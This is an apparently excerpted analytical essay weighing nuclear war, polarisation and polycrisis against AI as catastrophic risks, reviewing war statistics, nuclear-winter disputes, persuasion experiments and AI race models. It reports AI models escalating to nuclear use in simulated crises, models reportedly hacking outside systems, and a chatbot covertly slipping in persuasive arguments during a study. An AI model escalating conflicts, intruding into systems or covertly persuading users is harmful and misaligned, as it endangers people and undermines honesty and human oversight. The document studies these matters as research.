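But a test can fail to find a change that happened. Clauset calculates that the long peace would have to last about another hundred years before it could be clearly distinguished from luck, and he concludes only that any change since 1945 cannot have been dramatic. Spagat, in a review of Braumoeller's book, objects that Braumoeller treated wars before and after 1945 as identical after failing to find a difference between them. Studies using other methods have found changes. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle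 deaths*, detected changes around 1910 and 1950, and *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) reports some evidence of a decline from 1947.

Part of the dispute is about what to measure. Clauset counts deaths, while Pinker often divides them by world population, which has grown so quickly that the rate nearly always appears to fall. For a threshold such as 10% of humanity, though, the share is the right measure. Pinker has also conceded to the World Economic Forum that recent wars had wiped out about 30 years of progress on war deaths, although he said the world was still doing better than in the 1950s to 1980s.

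The pattern of war probably did change after 1945, but it seems unwise to rely on that change. Pinker's most useful point is that war can become less likely while the worst possible war becomes more destructive. Nuclear weapons have plausibly had both effects, so a century of data on conventional wars can't show whether the world is safer overall.

### The chance of nuclear war

How nuclear war compares with AI as a risk depends on the chance that it happens, the number of people it would kill, and the chance that the survivors never recover. People who agree on one of these often disagree widely about the others.

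Estimates of the annual probability of full-scale nuclear war are scarce and rather weak. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, a paper on what people could eat after a catastrophe, cites two models that put it at about 1%. At least two rival states have had nuclear weapons since 1949. The chance of avoiding such a war over those 77 years would have been 2% if the risk had been 5% a year, 46% if it had been 1%, and 93% if it had been 0.1%. The absence of a nuclear war is therefore decent evidence against a risk of 5% a year, but it is little help in deciding between 1% and 0.1%.

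There are reasons to think the risk has risen. When India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, India attacked air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles. Both governments then took steps to avoid escalation, which is somewhat reassuring. SIPRI researcher Matt Korda says that leaders of increasingly authoritarian nuclear states may not receive accurate information in a crisis. Officials similarly misled China's leaders during the country's famine by reporting harvests that didn't exist.

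### How many people would die

Nuclear blasts would kill millions, but in the worst forecasts most victims starve in countries that were not bombed. Soot from burning cities rises into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out. It blocks sunlight for years, so temperatures drop and harvests fail. *Extinction of the human species* cites estimates by Xia and colleagues (2022) that over two billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and over five billion after one between Russia and the United States.

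The main critics work at American nuclear weapons laboratories. Jon Reisner's team at Los Alamos predicts much less soot in the upper atmosphere. *A non alarmist model of nuclear winter* traces the disagreement largely to firestorms, the giant fires whose rising air lifts soot high enough to stay up. A group at Rutgers University expects nuclear attacks to cause them, while Los Alamos finds them very unlikely even in cities with plenty to burn. A third group, at Lawrence Livermore, found that firestorms could well lift the soot that high if they formed, but did not estimate how often they would. Neither weapons laboratory modelled the much larger hydrogen bombs that make up most of the American and Russian arsenals, so their results are less reassuring about a war between those two countries.

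Small disagreements also multiply. *Nuclear winter scepticism* discusses an argument that an influential 2008 study overestimated the soot by a factor of about 191. That factor is the product of six corrections, none larger than about 8.5 and most between 1.5 and 2.5. One reply accepts the structure of the calculation but disputes several of its inputs. Famine deaths after a large nuclear war could be in the tens of millions or in the billions, depending on whose soot estimates one believes.

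*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies review requested by the US Congress, found large uncertainties at every step, including what would burn in a modern city, how high the smoke would rise and whether countries would keep trading food. The review committee ran no models of its own. It criticised earlier studies for assuming tens of thousands of warheads, whereas its own largest scenario uses 2,000.

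Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that scientists have been divided on this question by employer since the 1980s. University researchers tend to find severe cooling, which would make even a successful first strike suicidal, while researchers at the laboratories that design the weapons tend to find that the danger is overstated. This split doesn't show who is right about firestorms, but it is a good reason for the two sides to work together, which Ross says the laboratories have avoided.

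### Leading on deaths and trailing on extinction

On these numbers, war causes more expected deaths than AI only under some assumptions. The table shows expected deaths over a century under different assumptions about full-scale nuclear war, counting at most one such war.

| Deaths if the war happens | War risk of 1% a year | War risk of 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 3.2 billion | 480 million |
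| 1 billion | 630 million | 95 million |
| 200 million | 130 million | 19 million |

If every AI catastrophe killed all eight billion people now alive, Ord's one-in-ten estimate would give 800 million expected deaths. Expected deaths from war exceed that in only one of the six cases, which combines a high risk of war with a severe nuclear winter. The ranking is just as sensitive to the estimate for AI. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 1%, expected deaths from AI would be 80 million, and war would lead in five of the six cases.

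War is a much weaker rival to AI as a cause of extinction. *Extinction of the human species* judges that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause it directly. Ord's estimate of one in 1,000 for an existential catastrophe from nuclear war is a hundredth of his estimate for AI. If the risk of full-scale war is 1% a year, the chance of one within a century is 63%, so Ord's figure implies that humanity would recover from all but about one in 630 such wars. That is optimistic if five billion people starve, though about three billion would still be left to rebuild.

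We can't get a better estimate from the statistics of past wars. Under Clauset's power law, a war with as many battle deaths as there are people alive would be about 27 times rarer than the Second World War, which gives it roughly a 2% chance per century. That is an absurd forecast, since most people are not soldiers. If each tenfold increase in size beyond the Second World War made wars 30 times rarer instead of 3.4 times, the chance would fall to about one in 16,000 per century. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 300, and no war has been large enough to show which is closer. Braumoeller extends the same kind of curve two or three orders of magnitude past the data and concludes that "we're all going to die", and Spagat objects to his conclusion for this reason.

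Someone who cares mainly about people alive today can reasonably argue for putting nuclear war first, especially if they doubt the high estimates of AI risk. If their main concern is whether humanity has a future, that argument holds up only if they also count war's effect on other dangers.

Ord uses great-power war as an example of a risk factor for that reason. He guesses that removing the threat of it would cut total existential risk by a tenth, or about 1.7 percentage points, and he puts the risk from nuclear war itself at 0.1 percentage points. On his numbers, well over 90% of the existential danger from great-power war comes from its effects on other risks. Governments at war, or preparing for it, fund new weapons, stop sharing information and accept risks with new technology that they would otherwise refuse. His guess is rough, but the direct danger would be the larger part only if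 the guess were more than eight times too high.

### AI in military decisions

AI could also make war more likely. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear states, all but North Korea and Israel, have promised in some form to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A promise about the final decision still allows officers to use AI to interpret intelligence and draft the options a leader chooses from. If one side's systems can plan an attack in minutes, leaders on the other side may feel they have to respond before anyone has checked whether a warning is real.

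There is even a reason to break the promise. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that a nuclear threat can be more believable if an automated system backs it, because nobody can lose their nerve and call it off.

AI may also threaten deterrence by making nuclear weapons easier to find. A country is safe from a surprise nuclear attack if enough of its weapons would survive to strike back, which is why governments hide them in submarines and on mobile launchers. Software that could locate them by combining satellite images with other sensor data would make a first strike more tempting for the side that had it. It would also give the other side a reason to fire early in a crisis, before its weapons were destroyed. In principle, the same software could reduce the danger by exposing false alarms.

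Payne tested how AI models handle a nuclear crisis. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two rival superpowers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a player's choice with a more aggressive one, without telling the opponent.

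Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, or went further, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases accidents pushed GPT-5.2 beyond an already extreme choice.

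Jensen and colleagues found far more caution. They gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, varied the country and wording, and asked each question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, no model selected the use of nuclear weapons more than 2% of the time. Threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

The two results differ partly because Payne counted games, which lasted about 16 turns on average, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. A 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn would lead to it in about 28% of games. This doesn't fully explain why the same model, GPT-5.2, reached 64%. The rest of the gap probably comes from the pressure of playing against an opponent in games that always had a winner. Real crises also have opponents and deadlines, so Payne's design is closer to the situation people worry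 about. But a model may treat a simulation as a game to be won, and a government adviser using the same software would presumably ask it to do something other than win.

Inconsistency may be a bigger practical problem than aggression. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions that Jensen and colleagues asked, and for 24% the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States, which might reflect real differences in strategy rather than bias. The multiple-choice format also distorted some results. Several models often refused to cooperate on arms control, but when the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, 14 of the 24 answers on arms control were "none of the above", and all 14 proposed conditional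 cooperation.

Neither experiment included people for comparison. Payne describes an earlier one that did. In it, Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. All of these models now have more capable successors, which may behave differently. The experiments are good evidence that a military should not trust a model's advice without testing it under pressure, but weak evidence about how likely nuclear war is.

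A government might also go to war because it fears the AI a rival could build. If leaders believed, even wrongly, that a rival was a year away from systems powerful enough to disable their defences, they might attack while they still could, perhaps by bombing data centres and power stations. Competition between states to build AI first makes that belief more likely. Governments have used this reasoning before. Pinker cites the fear that "the smoking gun" would be "a mushroom cloud", which helped to justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003, although Iraq turned out to have no nuclear weapons programme. Attacking a nuclear-armed rival would be far more dangerous than attacking Iraq, and that should deter most leaders, but those who thought they were about to lose everything anyway would be harder to deter.

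## Political polarisation as a danger in itself and as a cause of others

People who rank polarisation first usually argue that a divided country deals badly with every other danger. Its voters forgive leaders who break the rules, and its parties can't agree on how to respond to a war, a pandemic or a new technology. But polarisation covers both disagreement and dislike, and the evidence of harm is not equally strong for both.

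### Disagreement and hostility

Issue polarisation is how far apart political camps are on policy, for example on tax or immigration. Affective polarisation is how much each camp's supporters dislike the other side. Two people can hold nearly the same views on tax and still loathe each other's party.

Researchers measure disagreement by asking people where they stand on a set of policies and calculating how far apart the camps are. In the United States, they measure hostility with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party or its supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The usual score is people's rating of their own side minus their rating of the other. The only historical equivalent in Europe, according to *Affective polarization in Europe*, is a question about how much people like or dislike each party, from 0 to 10. That question is about parties, so someone who despises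 a party's leaders but gets on well with neighbours who vote for it will seem hostile.

Partisan hostility is not rising everywhere. Garzia and Ferreira Da Silva (2025), in *In-Party Love, Out-Party Hate, and Affective Polarization in Twelve Established Democracies*, cite an analysis by Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro in which the gap between partisans' ratings of their own side and the other shrank in six of twelve countries. Among the twelve, feelings towards other parties cooled most in the United States, where the average partisan rated their own side 27.4 points above the other in 1978 and 56.3 points above it in 2020.

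The gap between how people rate their own party and how they rate others can also hide a fall in both ratings. In twenty Western democracies between 1996 and 2017, people came to like their own party less and dislike other parties more. If someone's rating of their own party falls from 80 to 60 and their rating of an opposing party falls from 40 to 20, the gap is still 40 points.

People also misjudge how far apart they are. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, asked Americans about buying environmentally friendly products. Republicans were moderately in favour, but Democrats thought the typical Republican was against. Republicans guessed Democrats' views much more accurately. Some people are therefore hostile to their opponents over views that few of those opponents hold.

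### Civil war and the breakdown of government

Polarisation could be a catastrophe in its own right if it led to civil war. The American Civil War killed roughly 700,000 people out of 31 million, or about 2%. The same share of today's US population would be more than seven million people, far above the one-million threshold but only about 1% of the deaths needed to meet the 10% threshold. A civil war in a nuclear-armed country could be much worse if factions fought over the weapons, though most of that harm would count as harm from nuclear war.

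The evidence that hostility leads to civil war is thin. Respondents to the survey in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) think polarisation contributes to violence within countries, but their answers are opinions about causes. Partisan hostility in the United States doubled over four decades without a civil war. Civil war also requires armed groups and a state too weak or too divided to stop them.

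Deadlock is more common and kills far fewer people. Belgium's parties took 541 days to form a government in 2010 and 2011, but a caretaker government kept public services running. A more serious danger is that one side captures the state and its own voters allow it.

### Why voters tolerate their own side's abuses

Elections protect democracy only if politicians who break its rules lose votes. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, worked out how this protection could fail even if every voter valued democracy. In their model, voters prefer candidates whose policies are close to their own, and they also dislike candidates who break democratic rules. Suppose two candidates differ on one issue and one of them breaks the rules. The voters who will choose the more democratic candidate, whichever one that is, have views within a band around the midpoint between the two platforms.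 The width of the band is

δ / (α × *d*)

where δ is the weight voters give to democracy, α is the weight they give to the issue, and *d* is the distance between the platforms. If the parties move twice as far apart, the band becomes half as wide. It also contains fewer people if voters leave the middle for the extremes. Voters outside the band may still value democracy, but they think the other side's policies would be worse than the abuse.

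Graham and Svolik tested the model in 2018 on 1,691 Americans in a nationally representative survey. Each respondent made 16 choices between two invented candidates for a state legislature, whose party, policies, age, profession and other details varied at random. In some contests, one candidate also supported an undemocratic practice, such as closing polling stations in areas that supported the other party, ignoring court rulings or prosecuting critical journalists. Most respondents had recognised these practices as undemocratic a few weeks earlier, so ignorance does not explain their choices.

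| Contests or voters | Vote share lost by the undemocratic candidate |
|---|---|
| All contests | 11.7 points |
| Contests with realistic combinations of party and policy | 3.5 points |
| A simulated electorate of centrists only | 12.9 points |
| A simulated electorate of the most extreme voters only | 3.0 points |

Only 13.1% of those who would otherwise have backed their own party's candidate switched sides when that candidate took an undemocratic position. Voters in both parties were about half as harsh on their own side's abuses as on the other side's. A loss of 3.5 points would matter in a close race, but a candidate who expected 54% of the vote could break the rules and still win.

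A real election gave a similar result. The night before Montana's special election for Congress in 2017, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Many people had already voted by post, so Graham and Svolik could compare them with people who voted on election day. Only voters in politically moderate areas punished Gianforte, who won by six points.

The survey experiment is better evidence about the effects of disagreement than about the effects of hostility. Graham and Svolik assigned the candidates' platforms at random, so they could show that wider policy gaps made respondents more tolerant of abuses. They could not assign partisanship at random, and strong partisans may differ from other people in many ways.

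Later researchers support the main finding but dispute the size of the effect. The University of Rochester reports that Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors American democracy, ran a similar experiment and found that party loyalty outweighed everything else for both Democrats and Republicans. Scoggins (2022), in *When Are Democracies at Risk of Democratic Decline?*, combined the results of many such experiments and found that voters reliably punish undemocratic behaviour, but that the average obscures the results in the contests that matter most. Huang, Lovett and Helmke argue that a ballot with a single race exaggerates the problem. Respondents who could vote in several races could punish one candidate and still support their party elsewhere, and the total penalty rose from 11% to 17.9%.

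Hypothetical votes could also make people look more principled than they are. Incerti found that corrupt politicians lose about 32 points in survey experiments but none in field experiments, partly because survey respondents can give answers that sound good and lose nothing by it. Graham and Svolik's design reduces this problem by making people give up policies they want, but the sacrifice is still hypothetical.

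Partisan loyalty isn't the only explanation either. *The demand side of democratic backsliding* reports that, in an experiment in Poland, voters with a strongly liberal idea of democracy punished even their own party's candidates for abuse, while those with weaker liberal norms tolerated more of it. Voters in a bitterly divided country sometimes punish abuse too. When Turkey's authorities annulled the opposition's narrow victory in Istanbul in 2019, the opposition won the repeat election by a wide margin.

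### Whether warmer feelings protect democracy

If hostility caused this tolerance, reducing hostility should make people less willing to excuse their own side. American experiments have mostly failed to find this. *Putting the affect into affective polarisation* describes one by Broockman and colleagues, who led participants to believe that an unusually generous partner in a money game supported the other party. Participants came to like that party more, but the researchers found no direct effect on democratic norms. Santoro and Broockman, in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, had supporters of opposing parties describe their perfect day to each other. Participants felt warmer towards the other party's voters but not its politicians, and their attitudes to democratic accountability did not change.

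The results differ outside the United States. The University of Bergen describes a 2026 experiment by Harteveld and colleagues with about 18,000 people in nine democracies. Some participants had to list at least three things that supporters of their favourite and least favourite parties had in common. This raised their rating of the disliked group by almost four points on average, and made them less likely to avoid its members or approve of discrimination against them. In Britain, Germany, Poland and Sweden, it also improved at least one attitude to the political system, such as acceptance of opponents' right to stand for election. It had no such effect in the United States, and in Italy some attitudes got worse. Support for aggression against opponents, already very low, did not fall overall, which is weak evidence that dislike does not lead directly to civil war.

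One of the researchers, Berntzen, suggests that American polarisation may now be too severe for this kind of experiment to reduce. That could explain why the writing task barely changed Americans' feelings, but it doesn't explain Broockman's result, because the money game did make people warmer but didn't improve their democratic attitudes.

Fear of political opponents may weaken voters' commitment to democracy more than dislike of them does. Freitag, Kiemes and Wuttke (2025) corrected German voters' false beliefs about how committed their opponents were to democracy. This reduced voters' own willingness to subvert democratic norms from 0.25 to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, closely matching an earlier result. People seem to excuse abuses partly because they expect the other side to commit them first.

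### What AI does to political opinions

AI chatbots can change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models told to persuade them on a political issue. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by an estimated 15.9 points on a 100-point scale. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point. The number of factual claims mattered much more, and nearly 30% of the claims in the most persuasive conversations were inaccurate.

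*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

Changing people's opinions doesn't necessarily change their behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI increased the signing of real petitions by 19.7 points, but found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour.

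AI persuasion can also reduce polarisation when a chatbot argues against people's existing views. Hruschka and Appel (2026) found in *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence* that 1,035 participants' most polarised opinions became more moderate after such conversations. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (2025), a chatbot reduced polarisation by 20 percentage points in one experiment, and the effect lasted a month. *Beyond argumentation* reports that people with extreme positions also became more moderate when AI didn't argue with them and only prompted them to set out their supporting arguments.

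AI can also reduce partisan hostility. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people who talked to an opposing-party chatbot that agreed with them felt warmer towards that party. People who talked to an own-party chatbot that disagreed with them mainly felt colder towards their own party. Both effects lower the usual hostility score, but only the first makes people friendlier to opponents.

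Lira Luttges and colleagues found that talking for ten minutes to a chatbot playing a typical supporter of the other party raised people's warmth towards that party by 4.3 points. In another experiment, participants chose between a short conversation with a real opponent and three minutes thinking about their own death. Talking to the opposing chatbot first raised the share who chose the conversation from 61% to 67%.

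### From the laboratory to a whole society

In most of these studies, researchers set up a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a general-purpose assistant. For eight weeks, one group's assistant slipped in arguments against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. This moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single, openly persuasive conversation moved another group's by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical referendum, these effects would shift the vote by 1 point and 21 points respectively.

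Universal basic income rarely came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, 40% of the first group never saw it mentioned. That can't fully explain the small effect, though. If all of the effect came from the other 60%, it would be about 0.06 standard deviations among them, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Arguments subtle enough to go unnoticed apparently persuade people less than open ones.

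The effects also fade, some much faster than others. The table includes a side experiment in which Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it.

| Experiment | What changed | Follow-up | Share of effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Opinions on political issues | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026, with debaters) | Opinions on political issues | 5–10 months | 14% |
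| Velez and colleagues | Opinions of social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Warmth towards the other party | 1 week | About 11%, too little to distinguish from zero |

The field experiment is good evidence against the fear that a company could quietly change a country's politics through its chatbot within a few months. But it covers only one fairly obscure policy, and a company could keep trying for years. The assistant also argued against its users' views. The experiment did not test an assistant that flattered those views to keep its users as customers, which might push the camps further apart. Chatbots did not cause most of the American hostility, which had already doubled by 2020, before many people used them.

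### Where polarisation could still rank first

The case for polarisation as the greatest source of expected harm is weak if we count only its direct effects, because the worst of these are rare or limited to one country. It is stronger if we also count the other risks that polarisation increases. On Ord's estimates, unaligned AI accounts for about 60% of total existential risk this century, so polarisation would rank above AI only if removing it cut the total by more than 60%. That seems very unlikely, since companies and governments would still compete to build AI even if voters got on well.

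But polarisation could plausibly be the largest of the drivers. If ending polarisation cut the risk from unaligned AI from Ord's 10% to 8%, the reduction would be larger than the 1.7 points he expected from removing the threat of great-power war. It might do this by ending partisan deadlock over AI laws, or by making voters less willing to let their own leader take personal control of the technology. Nobody has measured either effect on AI risk, so the two-point reduction is only an illustration.

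Even then, programmes to make partisans like one another would probably be a poor use of the next million dollars. Their effects on feelings can disappear within a week, and in the United States the programmes don't seem to change attitudes to democracy. Some disagreement is also worth having. *The evolving study of political polarization* cites critics who worry that efforts to reduce polarisation can hide real grievances about power and justice. Correcting false beliefs about what opponents would do with power looks more promising, because it has made people less willing to break the rules themselves.

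## How interlocking crises shape the danger from AI

Polarisation, authoritarian rule and war can worsen one another, and all three may affect how carefully people develop AI. Many people now call crises that interact in this way a "polycrisis". Edgar Morin, a French theorist of complex systems, and Anne Brigitte Kern coined the word in the 1990s. They argued that the world's most vital problem was how its many problems reinforced one another, rather than any single threat. Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the European Commission, later applied the word to Europe's overlapping troubles over migration, debt and Brexit. The economic historian Adam Tooze popularised it in 2022, when the pandemic, climate change and Russia's invasion of Ukraine were disrupting the world at once.

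### How crises spread

Researchers at the Cascade Institute in Canada have developed a detailed causal model of a polycrisis, much of which Mark, Holder and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Polycrisis*, accept. It has three elements:

- A stress is a slow pressure that weakens a system over years, such as growing inequality.
- A trigger is a sudden event, such as the failure of a large bank.
- A crisis occurs when a trigger pushes a weakened system out of its normal range and this harms large numbers of people.

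The system is like a ball in a bowl. Stresses make the bowl shallower, so a smaller push will knock the ball out. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks had bought opaque investments based on overpriced housing and had become heavily dependent on one another. The collapse of Lehman Brothers was then enough to start a chain of defaults. A crisis ends when the system settles into a stable state, but that state may be a bad one. Poverty and repression can be very stable, which is why people worry about lock-in.

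Crises can spread from one system to another in several ways:

- Two systems share a stress. An ageing population strains both hospitals and public finances.
- One trigger hits several systems. Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted supplies of both energy and food.
- A stress in one system produces a trigger in another. A warming climate brings people into contact with unfamiliar animals, one of which may pass on a virus that starts a pandemic.
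- A crisis in one system adds to the stresses in another. Covid-19 deepened economic inequality.
- Two crises make each other worse. War takes money and attention away from climate policy, while climate disasters drive migration and conflict over resources.

Some of these effects form loops. For example, economic trouble can help nationalist leaders win power. If they then withdraw from trade and international institutions, the economy suffers further, which they can also blame on foreigners.

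A polycrisis always involves several systems and has already begun to cause harm, whereas a systemic risk is only a chance of harm and may concern a single system.

*Time* magazine called polycrisis "the buzzword of the day" in January 2023, and critics doubt that it explains much. The political scientist Daniel Drezner described polycrisis arguments as neo-Malthusian, meaning that they put too much blame on population growth and shrinking resources. Others object that the word hides specific causes, such as the pursuit of profit. Mark and colleagues also report the criticism that people see connections between events that have little to do with one another, and that one response can ease several crises. (A country that replaces imported gas with solar power, for example, cuts its emissions and also depends less on a hostile supplier.)

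The Cascade Institute's researchers think Drezner misrepresents them. They answer the charge of vagueness by arguing that a clear definition of "polycrisis" makes people identify the causal links between crises. This defends their own research well, but it doesn't help when politicians use the word without naming any links.

Mark and colleagues object instead that societies change all the time and may have no normal state to be pushed out of. They define a crisis as a period of high, generally rising risk in which people must make urgent decisions. The Cuban Missile Crisis qualifies even though the feared war never happened. The current period of AI development would also qualify if the higher estimates of its danger are right.

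### Why a divided world might build more dangerous AI

The argument that other crises raise the risk from AI has five premises:

1. AI is safer if developers take more time and care over it.
2. Rivalry between states, like competition between companies, rewards speed and secrecy.
3. International bodies are too weak to verify limits that would slow everyone down together.
4. Polarisation stalls or reverses national laws that could make AI safer.
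5. Authoritarian governments stop outsiders from discovering and reporting dangerous mistakes.

If these claims are true, the same technology is more dangerous in a divided world than in a cooperative one, whether or not AI helped cause the divisions.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard model of the race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

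A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 each team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any of the teams is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than victory by an equally careful rival, so the gain is ε*se*/μ. But with *n* teams, it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The cost is therefore ε/*n*. Gain and cost balance when

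*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

If this value exceeds 1, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise, safety falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises. It also falls as μ shrinks, because skill then matters less relative to cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas with μ = 1, which means that dropping all precautions helps a team as much as the largest possible advantage in capability.

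| Chance of disaster | No team knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Total ignorance is always safest, because nobody knows that a rival is close behind. It was also fairly realistic in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies can now compare their models on public tests, so the last two columns are more relevant. In this table, openness about capabilities is safer than secrecy at moderate enmity and equally safe at maximum enmity. If skill matters more than it does in the table, openness is the more dangerous option at maximum enmity. Even then, secrecy makes it harder for rivals to build the trust they need for an agreement.

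The percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that the first AI decides everything, that precautions always slow a team down, and that no government can impose a rule on all the teams. If customers prefer safer products, a company might lose little by being careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes that a disaster affects all the teams equally.

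Fear of disaster restrains the teams in this model, since a winner that has cut corners may ruin itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion. In its model, both sides race however terrible the shared catastrophe would be, because each expects the same danger whatever it does. A government that thought its restraint would make a catastrophe less likely would still have a reason to slow down.

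### How much a common rule could achieve

A newer model, from Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), quantifies the benefit of slowing down together. It covers three companies in the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company gains from reaching the second stage earlier but bears only part of the extra danger.

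| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| All follow a common rule on how much computing power goes to research | 69 months | 4.1% |

If the companies had to use 25% of their computing power for safety instead of 5%, but could still race, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%. A company that slowed down alone would achieve much less than a rule that applied to all of them, because its rivals would only partly match its slowdown.

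The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from an example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also sets the strength of competition at whatever level makes the companies race at the assumed speed, so the model can't show that competition makes them race. It shows how much a common rule would help if competition does. That benefit also depends on safety research making rapid progress in the extra time. If it made none, a slower transition would only add months of living with dangerous systems.

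Gan's conclusion about openness seems to contradict that of Armstrong and colleagues because the two consider different kinds of sharing. If every company published its discoveries immediately, they would slow to the same pace as under the common rule, because each would have all of its rivals' discoveries and nobody could get ahead. Knowing only that a rival is close behind gives a company a reason to hurry. Real companies would publish late and keep some work private, and foreign competitors would read whatever they published.

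Rivalry between states matters most for that last problem. A government could impose a common rule on the companies in its own country, but it may refuse if it expects another country to overtake them.

### The record of 2025 and 2026

The American government was open about this reasoning. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the AI Action Plan of July 2025 described the United States as being in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, primarily against China, and treated light regulation as the way to win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. It also predicts that a race would take time and money away from safety research and make it much harder for the two countries to cooperate on it.

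Fear of authoritarian government adds to the rivalry. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite the AI Now Institute, a research group, which observes that people often justify beating China by assuming that America would build better values into its AI. In the racing model, this belief raises *e*. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would mean permanent dictatorship may consider it as bad as a disaster, and will take almost any risk to prevent it. The belief could make a catastrophe more likely even if it is correct.

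Companies also behaved roughly as the racing models predict, apparently continuing to race even when they knew about the danger. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In a leaked prospectus for investors, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation of more than two trillion dollars and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

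AI companies also showed signs of restraint. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. President Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions". But the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race, although its audits could make AI somewhat safer.

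International efforts were weaker still. The Next Web reported that six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. They promised to warn one another about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or shared limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, according to Al Jazeera, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight. These efforts show that rivalry has not ended all cooperation, but they are poor evidence that anyone could verify a limit on the leading companies, because so many of the most important participants are missing.

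A strong international body may not be necessary, though. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites in the late 1980s because both governments wanted a treaty, not because the UN could force them to. Weak institutions may therefore be mostly a result of rivalry, in which case the second and third premises describe the same problem. Checking AI would be harder in some ways, because missiles are easier to count than training runs.

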